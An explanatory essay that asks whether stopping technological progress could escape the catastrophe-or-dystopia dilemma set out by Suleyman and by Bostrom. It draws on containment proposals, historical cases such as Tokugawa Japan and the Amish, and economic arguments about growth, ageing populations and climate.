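# Is Stopping Technology a Third Option Between Catastrophe and Dystopia?

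## The choice between catastrophe and dystopia

Some writers on the future of technology argue that inventions are becoming so powerful that leaving them unchecked invites catastrophe, because somebody will eventually misuse them or lose control of them. But preventing that, they say, would take so much surveillance and coercion that the result would be a dystopia. The claim that powerful technology leads to either catastrophe or dystopia is called the dilemma.

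The name comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book for general readers by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Suleyman narrates the book in the first person, so the argument is usually credited to him alone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had already set out a similar idea more precisely. Neither Suleyman nor Bostrom recommends stopping technology as the way out, though the way each states the problem makes it natural to ask why not.

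### Suleyman's coming wave

The wave of the title is a cluster of new technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology (the design and redesign of living organisms). Suleyman expects it to spread because, on his reading of history, nearly every important technology has. Ploughs, photography, telephones and aircraft all spread as they became cheaper and easier to use. He also thinks rivalry between states, very large profits and a research culture that prizes open publication now encourage the wave's spread. A government or company that holds back has to worry that its rivals won't.

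Inventors have little control over what follows from their inventions. In *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), an excerpt from the book, Suleyman recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified when most people only wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Humanity survived those surprises, but Suleyman worries about accidents and crimes involving much more powerful tools.

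Suleyman dwells on a biological example. At a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, a professor pointed out that a DNA synthesizer, a machine that prints custom DNA strands, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. Someone with graduate training in biology could soon use one to create pathogens deadlier and more contagious than anything in nature. The professor thought a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Suleyman reports this secondhand, and the others in the room refused to accept it.

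Scott Shapiro (2023), a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, describes a similar scenario from the book in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, written for the Guardian. A virus designed with AI kills half of those who catch it and causes more than a billion deaths within months. Suleyman also lists cyberattacks and automated wars. He treats these as tail risks, which are unlikely but enormously harmful events, and holds that even a slim chance of them calls for urgent attention. As Shapiro notes, the argument requires only capable AI, not a superintelligent machine that turns on its makers, because capable AI gives people so much more power.

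Suleyman also fears that some governments will try to slow the spread of these powers by authoritarian means, with massive intrusions into private life. This could end in a global system that watches everyone all the time, which governments would justify as protection against the worst outcomes. Suleyman and Bhaskar also describe how technological failures could lead to this outcome. As small failures pile up, the public demands more control and the checks on government weaken, which makes room for the next intervention. A cataclysm would speed this up. So a world that starts by leaving technology open may still end up with a surveillance state after one or two disasters.

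Suleyman describes a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia, which balances openness and closure. Staying on it requires containment, his word for keeping meaningful control over a technology's development and spread, including the power to shut it down. In their short summary of *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman propose ten layers of containment. The innermost is technical safety built into the products, and layers further out include audits, the use of choke points to buy time, government licences and international treaties. Suleyman thinks the odds of staying on the path shrink as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful. He titles his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" but ends it by insisting that containment must be possible.

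The book gives two definitions of the dilemma, and only the second includes the risks of stopping technology. The first chapter says that a powerful generation of technology will sooner or later lead to catastrophe or dystopia. Under this definition, a society could at least try to avoid both by leaving the technology undeveloped. The glossary adds that "even their absence", meaning the absence of new technologies, might lead to such outcomes. This addition rests on a separate claim that societies which stop inventing tend to collapse, and anyone who doubts that claim can still accept the first definition. Suleyman also thinks moratoriums are unlikely, since he can't see states or companies giving up such valuable powers.

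### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it has no way of putting a ball back once it has been drawn.

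Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. The thought experiment supposes instead that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not then have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining his reasons, and explaining them would have spread the secret.

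Suppose he still convinces the US government to ban research in nuclear physics. Students and professors shut out of their field wonder why. Some of them figure out the reason, and some of those tell others, while scientists abroad make the discovery independently. After a few cities have been destroyed, governments try to confiscate the ingredients. Civilization can't do without metal, but the authorities can ban glass and seize batteries. People flee the cities. Police raid private homes, informants collect rewards, and anyone caught with forbidden materials may be executed on the spot.

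Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. Both of Suleyman's outcomes appear in the story, and a ban on research prevents neither. But the ban comes after Szilard has already made the discovery, when officials are trying to hold back an idea that any inventive student will soon be able to rediscover. An earlier ban would have faced a different problem, because nobody before Szilard's walk in 1933 could have said which research to stop, which is one reason somebody might consider stopping all of it.

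The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom states that "if technological development continues", humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition is a world order with three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and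 governments have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment could deter. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, and with easy nukes each of them could destroy a city.

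Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, so the engineered virus in Suleyman's book would be close to the threshold. Suleyman and Bhaskar put the toll of the Second World War at 3 per cent of the world's population, and that of the Black Death at up to 30 per cent. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction. He wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and he thinks something well short of extinction would be enough.

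He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. This position is more modest, and so easier to defend, than Suleyman's view that the bind is becoming inevitable.

A world can also be vulnerable without lone mass murderers. Bostrom imagines one in which a nuclear power that strikes first escapes nearly unharmed, so mutual fear could easily start a war. In another, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and millions of ordinary people cause a disaster through small, profitable acts. An experiment could also destroy the planet by accident. Preventing war between two frightened nuclear powers would require some authority above them, and more street cameras would do little to help. The dystopia in Bostrom's version of the dilemma could therefore be a world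 government in the wrong hands, as well as a police state.

He lists four possible ways of stabilizing a vulnerable world, that is, of keeping a vulnerability from turning into an actual catastrophe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual wide range of human motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

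The list follows from the definition. Changing people's motives, policing them better and governing the world better would each remove one feature of the semi-anarchic default condition. Restricting technology instead targets the hypothesis's opening clause, that development continues. Stopping looks like an escape because a civilization that draws no more balls can't draw a black one, and it could apparently keep its imperfect police, its sovereign states and its mixture of human motives. If development stops, the hypothesis no longer predicts devastation, but it doesn't predict safety either. Technologies already drawn from the urn, including nuclear weapons, would still exist.

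Bostrom expects little from the first two routes. One determined person might be enough to set off some disasters, so he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent. He considers a general halt to research "exceedingly unpromising", both unrealistic and extremely costly, although he favours holding back particular dangerous lines of work. The remaining routes are global governance and preventive policing, and the policing could extend to real-time surveillance of everybody. He does not say whether humanity should, all things considered, build either.

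### The objection that the dilemma is false

Catastrophe and dystopia may not be the only two options. Shapiro thinks ordinary law and custom already do much to restrain technology. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. He was universally condemned and imprisoned for three years, and by 2023 Shapiro knew of no similar reports. Shapiro also points to the European Union's AI Act, then still forthcoming, which would ban certain uses such as facial recognition in public spaces. He expects this kind of pushback, which requires neither a moratorium nor universal surveillance, to slow the most disturbing practices. He adds that AI has a history of "winters", long periods in which progress stalled and funding dried up, and that another one would give societies time to adapt. No such winter has come in the three years since, which weakens this part of his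 objection but not the part about law.

In *The Coming Wave book review* for HackSpace, Andrew Gregory suspects that Suleyman changes the meaning of "containment" partway through his argument. Gregory writes that Suleyman means the complete removal of a technology when he argues that containment never works, but something much closer to regulation when he recommends it at the end. Gregory concludes from history that regulation is imperfect and "frustratingly slow" but frequently effective in the end. Guns, cars, chemical weapons and electrical installations are still dangerous, but they do far less damage than they would without rules.

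The charge is about half right. Suleyman already uses "containing" in the first chapter to mean controlling and curbing as well as stopping, so he never restricts it to complete removal. Yet he holds past successes to a much stricter standard. Suleyman and Bhaskar mention the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, but deny that these count as "containment proper" because none of them stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology. If we only need to keep the worst uses in check, we don't have to meet that standard.

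Suleyman's better reply is that the new technologies differ from cars and crossbows in four important ways. Their effects are asymmetric, so a small group can do disproportionate damage. They develop unusually fast. They are "omni-use", good for almost any purpose, which makes it hard to forbid the bad uses without losing the good ones. And they increasingly operate without human supervision. He writes that controlling something like this is "always going to be much harder than containing a constrained ...". *AI's Wave* (2024), by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes that line and emphasizes cost. Threatening the global order once took a large military or industrial build-up, but a local lab or a laptop might now be enough.

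Cost does seem to be the deciding factor. Suleyman and Bhaskar attribute the containment of nuclear weapons both to deliberate non-proliferation policy and to how complex and expensive the weapons are to make. Bostrom says much the same about Szilard's bomb. Physics therefore made the most impressive case of restraint easier, but it would not do the same for a cheap pathogen. Traffic law works without that advantage because its failures are tolerable. A country can lose people on the roads every day and still consider its rules a success.

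In Shapiro's own example, the authorities punished the gene-editing scientist after the twins had been born. For most offences, punishment after the fact is good enough because it discourages the next person. But if he had released a virus capable of killing a billion people, the sentence would have come too late, and the threat of prison doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual. The record of ordinary law is therefore good evidence against the dilemma wherever a society can tolerate occasional failures, but poor evidence about anything resembling easy nukes. Neither Suleyman nor his reviewers settle the factual question of whether AI or synthetic biology will produce such a thing.

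Suleyman is less convincing when he responds to people who find the whole argument overblown. He attributes their doubts to "pessimism aversion", a gut refusal to face dark possibilities. That may be true of some of them, but a bad motive for doubting a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. Mitcham and Fuchs also wonder whether Suleyman's hopes for his own proposals show the same aversion.

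Another possible way out is for AI to solve the containment problem. Shapiro raises this as a jibe, asking why it shouldn't if Suleyman expects AI to solve the climate problem. Bostrom allows for something similar. He says a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent, although he warns that such protection may be impossible for some weapons. But this protection has to come from further invention, so a world that stopped inventing would have to do without it. In exchange, that world would hope to avoid both new dangerous inventions and the need for surveillance of every citizen. The question is whether stopping would escape both catastrophe and dystopia or only postpone one of them.

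## What counts as stopping, and what would make it a third option

Whether stopping technology would avoid both catastrophe and dystopia depends on what stops. It could mean pausing one line of virus research for two years, or ending invention everywhere. A good argument against ending all invention may not apply to the pause.

### Kinds of stopping

A partial moratorium halts work on a single technology or line of research. Bostrom, for example, would discourage work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material with less energy or in smaller plants. A standstill ends the development of all new technology worldwide, while existing technology stays in use.

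How much "every kind" covers depends on what counts as technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar define it as the application of scientific knowledge to produce tools or practical outcomes. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses the word much more broadly, to include language, double-entry bookkeeping and a manual of parliamentary procedure. If a standstill covered all of these, governments couldn't invent new kinds of treaty or inspection, which they might need to enforce it. A workable standstill therefore has to be narrower, and could cover new machines, materials, medicines and software but leave people free to reorganize their institutions.

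A halt can also be deliberate or accidental. Somebody decides on a moratorium and enforces it, whereas stagnation is a standstill or near-standstill that nobody chose. Something like stagnation used to be normal. Bostrom points out that for most of human history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice, although nuclear weapons did not exist then.

This difference matters because nobody has to police laboratories if technology stagnates for lack of good ideas. But a government can't choose to run out of ideas, so stagnation might be a third outcome without being a third option. Bostrom also imagines an intermediate case in which institutions or attitudes unintentionally block new development.

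A moratorium may have an end date or be open-ended, while relinquishment is permanent. A temporary halt only postpones the dilemma unless the world is better prepared when development resumes. If the halt covers all technology, any improvement would have to come from politics or from better use of existing technology.

It also matters whether the halt is worldwide. Bostrom observes that the collapse of a single society is unlikely to decide humanity's future as long as other advanced societies survive and carry on. The same is true if a single society stops inventing.

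A halt to new development is also different from giving up technology already in use. A country could stop designing nuclear weapons but keep the ones it has, or it could dismantle them all. Either way, it would still know how to build them. Bostrom thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium became harder, which would be technological regress, but he doubts that anyone can make that happen. So people who mainly fear today's arsenals would gain little from a halt to development, and nuclear disarmament would do little for those more worried about a future pathogen.

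### Bostrom's four futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four families of scenarios:

- Extinction, in which humans die out and nothing meaningful replaces them.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilization falls, recovers and falls again, indefinitely.
- Plateau, in which technology levels off, either near today's level or somewhat above it, and stays there.
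- Posthumanity, in which technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition.

He uses "posthuman condition" to mean something like a population of more than a trillion, a life expectancy of more than 500 years, or another change just as profound. Such a condition needn't involve altered bodies, and it could be wonderful or dreadful.

Bostrom considers a plateau unlikely because levelling off now would break several long trends. He calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. These trends show how big a change a standstill would be, but they are weaker evidence that it can't happen, because anyone who proposes a standstill is proposing to break them.

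He also asks what could make technology level off later, and knows of no physical law that would. Technical difficulty would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, and a long series of feasible steps would only delay progress, not stop it permanently. The remaining explanation is that humanity refuses to go further.

This reasoning relies on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". Funding and policy can change the order in which capabilities arrive. But if researchers neglect one route, they may reach the same capability by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

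The conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that even endless effort would fail. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on one technology, if it worked, could be an exception of the second kind. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved that there are no exceptions, and he invites readers who find the general idea plausible to look for some.

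If the conjecture is true, though, a partial moratorium can only delay an important capability, and only an effective end to development could prevent it for good. Suppose Bostrom's urn contains a black ball that gives people an important basic capability. If development continued, they would draw it sooner or later. Bostrom adds that people can obtain a capability without using it, so they might still hold a dangerous invention in check after making it. He thinks this may require far more policing and global governance.

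A plateau therefore looks like a natural third outcome, but it could also be a dystopia. A police state that forbade invention for ten thousand years would be both. Bostrom lists a plateau separately from extinction and collapse, but that doesn't show it is separate from dystopia, because he classifies futures by their level of technology, whereas the dilemma is about what goes wrong.

### Two ways to restate the dilemma

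Critics of a standstill may say that it merely restates the dilemma, and they could mean either of two things.

Suleyman and Bhaskar could mean that a standstill always involves one of the other two outcomes. It either turns into a catastrophe, because a society that stops inventing can't cope with its problems, or it needs a dystopia, because only a police state could enforce it. They make part of this argument. They describe a "Luddite reaction" of bans, boycotts and moratoriums as an equally plausible alternative to mass surveillance. But if stagnant societies tend to collapse, as they claim, this response leads to catastrophe too.

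Critics could instead mean that a standstill is a separate outcome but also a bad one, so adding it to the list makes the choice no easier. A world might stay free and peaceful for thousands of years and still miss the cures that further invention would have brought. Bostrom's objection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is of this kind, since he thinks a complete halt would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

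Anyone who calls a standstill bad but separate from catastrophe and dystopia accepts that there is a trilemma, meaning a choice among three unwelcome options. To deny the trilemma, they would have to argue that a standstill isn't separate. A bad third option can still be worth having, since a static world with no new medicines could be less bad than mass death or a permanent police state.

These claims are easy to confuse because "catastrophe" has two senses. In the dilemma, it means a disaster that kills people or wrecks civilization on a huge scale. But an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies. If we use this wider sense in the dilemma, a permanent standstill may count as a catastrophe just because of the potential it gives up. The trilemma would then disappear, even though nobody had shown that such a world would collapse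 or need a police state.

Critics who claim that a standstill "turns into" a catastrophe have to show that stopping would help cause the catastrophe, and within a period that people have reason to care about. It isn't enough to show that a standstill would eventually end in extinction. As Bostrom remarks, any species that doesn't last literally forever will at some time cease to exist, and this is also true if invention continues.

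### Four tests for a third option

A standstill would be a genuine third option if it passed four tests:

1. It is distinct. It isn't a catastrophe or a dystopia, and it doesn't depend on one.
2. It is reachable. There is some realistic way for the world to get there from here.
3. It is lasting. It holds for long enough to be worth the trouble, and doesn't break down into the disaster that people adopted it to avoid.
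4. It is better. People would have good reason to prefer it to both catastrophe and dystopia.

If a technological standstill were distinct from catastrophe and dystopia but unreachable, it would matter only as a thought experiment. If it were distinct, reachable and lasting but no better than the other two, we would have a third option but no reason to choose it.

Bostrom raises similar difficulties for the idea of deliberately giving up technological development. Research and invention look unstoppable at present, so to reach a standstill, enough people would have to come to oppose them, and Bostrom asks how that would happen. He also asks how the decision would take effect everywhere, with no country or underground movement carrying on, and how the policy would then last for tens of thousands of years and beyond without being overturned.

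His last difficulty is that stopping must be a distinct outcome, so whatever produces the halt must not itself create a posthuman condition, as mind control or intensive worldwide surveillance might. The problem is more direct for the dilemma, because a halt that relied on such methods would already be the dystopia people wanted to avoid.

Passing one test can make it harder to pass another. A government could make a standstill last longer by watching everybody, but that would make it less distinct from dystopia. Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses because complete stasis is possible. His example is a very stable political system that decides to keep things as they are, supported by greatly increased surveillance and population control. Many people would call this dystopian, and it is the version he finds easiest to imagine lasting.

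Not everyone needs a halt to last tens of thousands of years. Bostrom sets that standard because he is asking what could explain a permanent plateau. People who only want to get through the next century could settle for a much shorter halt, although the dangerous inventions would remain discoverable after it ended.

### Four cases

Two historical examples, a kind of treaty and a thought experiment show how much the word "stopping" can cover.

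| Case | What stops | Who chooses | How long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | Some technologies, and much foreign contact | The rulers | More than two centuries | One country |
| The Amish | The use of selected technologies | Each community | Open-ended | Scattered communities |
| A ban on one weapon | The development and possession of that weapon | Governments, by treaty | Permanent in intention | Worldwide |
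| A frozen planet | All new technology | Everybody or nobody | Thousands of years | Worldwide |

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted foreign trade and travel and tightly controlled gun-making. Their policy was clearly reachable, and it lasted for generations without bringing down the state. Whether it was distinct from dystopia depends on how harshly we judge a hereditary military government. But technology kept advancing. Japanese farmers and craftsmen went on improving their methods, and the shoguns couldn't control what foreigners invented or how they used it. In 1853 American warships, two of them steam-powered, arrived to press Japan to open its ports.

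The Amish are Christian communities, mostly in the United States and Canada, that decide for themselves which technologies to accept. Many Amish won't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, although they may accept a ride from a neighbour. They limit their own use of technology but don't try to stop others from developing it. Their way of life has lasted for generations without a police state, and it helps that people who dislike the rules can leave. A worldwide standstill couldn't offer that freedom, because there would be nowhere else to go and anyone who left to invent things would defeat its purpose. Amish restraint doesn't protect the Amish from the dilemma either, since an engineered virus would threaten them too.

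The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes close to a worldwide ban on one kind of weapon. Its members promise not to develop or use chemical weapons and to destroy any they have, so they agree both to halt the technology and to give it up. Inspectors visit factories and storage sites, but nobody has to monitor private life. Chemists still know how to make nerve agents, which fits Bostrom's point that having a capability doesn't mean using it. As far as its members comply, the ban passes all four tests for the weapons it covers. But it is too narrow to answer the whole dilemma, because governments can't ban a weapon nobody has thought of yet.

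The frozen planet is the only one of these cases on the same scale as the dilemma. H.F. describes a world close to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing the most good they can. Humans remain the dominant intelligent species on land for more than about 10,000 years. Advanced AI never has much effect, nobody uploads a mind to a computer, and everyone dies within about a century of birth. H.F. asks why humanity can't simply accept this condition.

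Technology doesn't quite stop in H.F.'s world, because engineers could still design better bridges or batteries. The world also depends partly on luck, since one condition is that nobody ever makes contact with aliens. H.F. sets aside whether anyone could stop AI development in practice and concentrates on whether such a world would be desirable. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had spoken to thought it wouldn't be. In January 2024, after discussing the post with readers, H.F. added a note saying that a permanent stall no longer seemed a realistic option, but didn't say whether it had also come to seem less desirable.

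A frozen planet might not last even if humanity achieved one. Bostrom (2009) writes that human evolution, both biological and cultural, is still going on. If something "magically" froze the human habitat in its present state, he thinks, Malthus would eventually turn out to be right. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Bostrom presumably means that families and cultures with many children would make up a growing share of each generation, and that farmers without new technology would eventually be unable to feed everyone. With birth rates now falling in most countries, this could take a very long time. A government could prevent the shortage by limiting how many children people have, but that would extend its control beyond inventions.

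## Whether a society that stops inventing would collapse

In their chapter on the dilemma, Suleyman and Bhaskar ask whether humanity should "get off the train" and declare a moratorium on technology. They answer no, because they expect a society that stops inventing to decline and probably collapse. If they are right, a standstill would lead to catastrophe more slowly, so it would fail the tests of being distinct and lasting.

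### Suleyman's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Living standards, and the promises that states make to their citizens, depend on economic growth.
2. In the long run, growth depends on new technology.
3. Meanwhile, ageing populations, scarce resources and climate change will make even present standards harder to keep up.
4. So a society without new technology will decline, and probably collapse.

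Suleyman and Bhaskar give the most detail on the third step. They expect the world's population to start falling within the next century. Countries will then lose workers, expertise and tax revenue, and retired people will spend their savings instead of investing them. They also expect demand for lithium, cobalt and graphite to rise by 500 per cent by 2030. Given pressures like these, they think "just standing still" would probably require productivity to double or triple worldwide. They also argue from history that civilizations normally collapse, because without new technologies they run into hard limits.

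They expect "at best decline but probably an implosion", and concede that some people might call this a third pole and the whole problem a "great trilemma". But only the implosion would be a catastrophe in the dilemma's sense, and someone could accept the first three steps without expecting an implosion.

### Why lasting growth needs new technology

The second step has good support. The Mercatus Center's *General-Purpose Technologies Are Key To Unleashing Economic Growth* recounts that economists once thought prosperity depended mainly on saving and investment. Most now regard innovation as critical, and the American economist Robert Solow did much to change their minds with two papers in 1956 and 1957.

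Solow's model starts from diminishing returns. A driver with one truck can move far more than a driver with none, but a second truck adds little. In a common version of the model:

output per worker = A × (capital per worker)^(1/3)

Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment, and A is the level of technology. If A stays the same, a country needs eight times as much capital per worker to double its output per worker, and sixty-four times as much to quadruple it.

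A larger stock of capital also needs more investment to maintain. Suppose A equals 1, a country invests 24 per cent of its output, 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, and its workforce grows by 1 per cent a year. Capital per worker will then settle at 8 units and output per worker at 2. At that point the country invests 0.48 units per worker each year, which is exactly what it needs (6 per cent of 8) to replace old equipment and equip new workers. Output per worker stops growing, and only continued increases in A can sustain its growth indefinitely.

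But in this model, output per worker stays at 2 units for as long as people keep replacing what wears out. A shrinking workforce raises it, since fewer workers share the same machines. If the workforce shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year instead of growing by 1 per cent, output per worker settles about 15 per cent higher. The effect of retirement on savings, which Suleyman points out, would lower it, and a fall in investment from 24 to 18 per cent of output would cancel the gain. Total output would still shrink with the workforce, which matters for debts and armies, but Solow's theory gives no reason to expect an implosion.

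In a 1957 paper, Solow applied the idea to the United States, where output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. He attributed about an eighth of the increase to extra capital and the rest to "technical change", his shorthand for anything else that raised output, including better schooling. A ban on new machines, materials, medicines and software would therefore stop only part of this technical change.

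Economists often make a stronger claim about productivity. Reamer (2014), in *The Impacts of Technological Invention on Economic Growth*, reports Paul Krugman's view that a country's ability to improve its standard of living depends almost entirely on raising output per worker. Merely maintaining current living standards would require less growth in output per worker.

Much of the world could also keep growing for a long time using technology that already exists. Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, the Economics Observatory distinguishes invention (having a new idea), innovation (turning it into a product) and diffusion (spreading it among users). A standstill would end invention and most innovation, but diffusion could continue. According to NERI's *Innovation and growth concepts and policy implications*, diffusion contributes much more to growth in most countries than inventions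 that are new to the world.

Spreading existing technology could still raise output a lot. World Bank figures put average output per person worldwide at a little under a third of the American level, after adjusting for prices. If every country caught up, world output would more than triple without any new inventions, which is more than the doubling or tripling that Suleyman and Bhaskar say the world needs. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because poor countries have had access to most of this technology for decades, and bad government, war and lack of schooling have held many of them back. Catching up also wouldn't raise output in countries that are already at the frontier.

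### Ageing and the promises of the state

The first step of the argument should be strongest for rich countries with ageing populations. Suppose one of these countries pays every retired person a pension of half the average wage, funded entirely by current workers. Each worker then contributes a share of their wage equal to one half divided by the number of workers per pensioner. That share is about 17 per cent with three workers per pensioner, and it doubles to 33 per cent with 1.5.

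Growth can hide most of this. If real wages rise by 1.5 per cent a year for forty years, they end up 81 per cent higher. If pensions meanwhile keep up with prices but not with wages, the 1.5 workers supporting each pensioner need to pay only about 18 per cent of their wages. The table sets the starting average wage at 100.

| Case | Average wage | Pension | Contribution rate | Wage after contribution |
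|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 3 workers per pensioner | 100 | 50 | 17% | 83 |
| 40 years on, 1.5 workers, no growth | 100 | 50 | 33% | 67 |
| 40 years on, 1.5 workers, growth, pension fixed in real terms | 181 | 50 | 18% | 148 |
| 40 years on, 1.5 workers, growth, pension still half the wage | 181 | 91 | 33% | 121 |

The rate in the third case is low partly because the economy grows and partly because the state lets pensioners fall behind, with their pension dropping from half the average wage to just over a quarter. If the state keeps the pension at half the average wage, workers pay 33 per cent with or without growth, but with growth both workers and pensioners can end up better off than their parents were.

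Without growth, somebody has to lose, and if workers bear the whole loss, their take-home pay falls by a fifth over forty years. The state could also raise the retirement age, and if that brought the ratio back up to two workers per pensioner, the rate would be 25 per cent. These choices are painful, but they do not amount to collapse. Greece lost about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013, a much faster loss than in the example, and remained a functioning democracy, though it had help from foreign lenders and could hope for a recovery.

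Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, recalls John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that by about now most people would need to work only three hours a day, because machines would do most of the work. Keynes was wrong about the hours, but real income per head in rich countries has risen roughly fivefold since then. A rich country that lost a fifth of its income would still be about four times as rich as it was in 1930.

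Debt works in a similar way to pensions. Suppose a government owes the equivalent of a year's national output and pays 2 per cent real interest. If the economy also grows by 2 per cent, the government can borrow to pay the interest without its debt rising relative to output. With no growth, keeping the debt stable requires taxes to exceed non-interest spending by 2 per cent of output. Roubini, in *Our Megathreatened Age*, puts public and private debt together at 330 per cent of world output in 2022, so a sudden stop could cause many defaults. But he also describes the slow decade after the 2008 financial crisis as a time when debts were high but servicing costs were low, with plenty of saving and little investment. Interest rates might well fall in a standstill for the same reason.

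Countries with shrinking populations have so far avoided collapse. Japan's population has been falling since 2008, and eastern Europe lost about 18 million people, around 6 per cent, between 1992 and 2016, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Global Fertility Collapse*. But these cases don't show whether a society could survive a technological standstill, because both places kept adopting new technology, much of it from abroad.

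The bigger danger may be political. When total income stops growing, one group can gain only if another loses. Suleyman and Bhaskar cite evidence from more than a hundred countries that those with less social mobility have more riots, revolutionary campaigns and civil wars. This is only indirect evidence about growth, since a fast-growing country can have a rigid class system. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued more directly in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant and more attached to democracy while they are getting richer, and less so when living standards stagnate. He acknowledged that the United States was an exception in the 1930s, when the Great Depression led to the New Deal there but helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany.

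Suleyman and Bhaskar also weaken this part of their argument. They describe populism and anger spreading through societies with the highest living standards ever known, while technology was advancing quickly. They predict that automation will destroy jobs and "crater tax receipts" just when people most need public services. A standstill would spare governments that shock. An ageing country short of workers might welcome some automation, but Suleyman and Bhaskar can't count both a shortage of workers and a shortage of jobs against the state without considering how far each would relieve the other.

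### Stopping at a bad moment

The philosopher William MacAskill fears a standstill for a different reason. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he worries that humanity could stall at an unsustainable level of technology, with problems that only further progress could solve. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still and is safe only after reaching the top.

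MacAskill gives the example of a world that stopped inventing in the 1920s. It would have depended on fossil fuels, with no good replacement for most of them. Eventually it would have run short of fuel or badly damaged the climate, even if it had never made another mistake. He also worries that a society could stop inventing after developing dangerous weapons but before developing defences against them, which is a question about standing risk.

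The example shows that a standstill can be unsustainable, but also that this depends on when it begins. People in the 1920s had hydroelectric dams but no nuclear reactors or practical solar panels. Today solar power is often the cheapest source of new electricity. The research group Ember found in its *Global Electricity Review 2025* that low-carbon sources produced about 41 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. A world that froze its technology now could keep building low-carbon power plants.

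Electricity is the easier part of cutting emissions. The International Energy Agency's *Net Zero Roadmap* of 2023 describes how the world's energy system could reach net zero emissions by 2050. About 35 per cent of the emissions cuts in 2050 come from technologies that were not yet on the market in 2023, such as new ways of making steel and cement and of powering ships and aircraft. The share was almost half in the agency's 2021 version. If a standstill allowed engineers to finish existing prototypes, some of these cuts would still be possible. Otherwise people would have to fly and build less, or go on emitting.

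Energy use releases about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If existing technology cut that by 65 per cent and the remaining 13 billion tonnes a year continued for a century, the total would be 1.3 trillion tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so this would add roughly 0.6°C to whatever warming had already happened. That would do serious harm, and more in every century that followed, but the warming would be slow enough for people to respond.

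Two things could make the outcome much worse. Governments might fail to build the clean energy they already know how to build, although that could happen with or without new inventions. The climate may also have tipping points, which a smooth estimate of 0.6°C leaves out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fragile, impermanent things* describes these as thresholds beyond which part of the Earth system moves from one stable state to a very different one.

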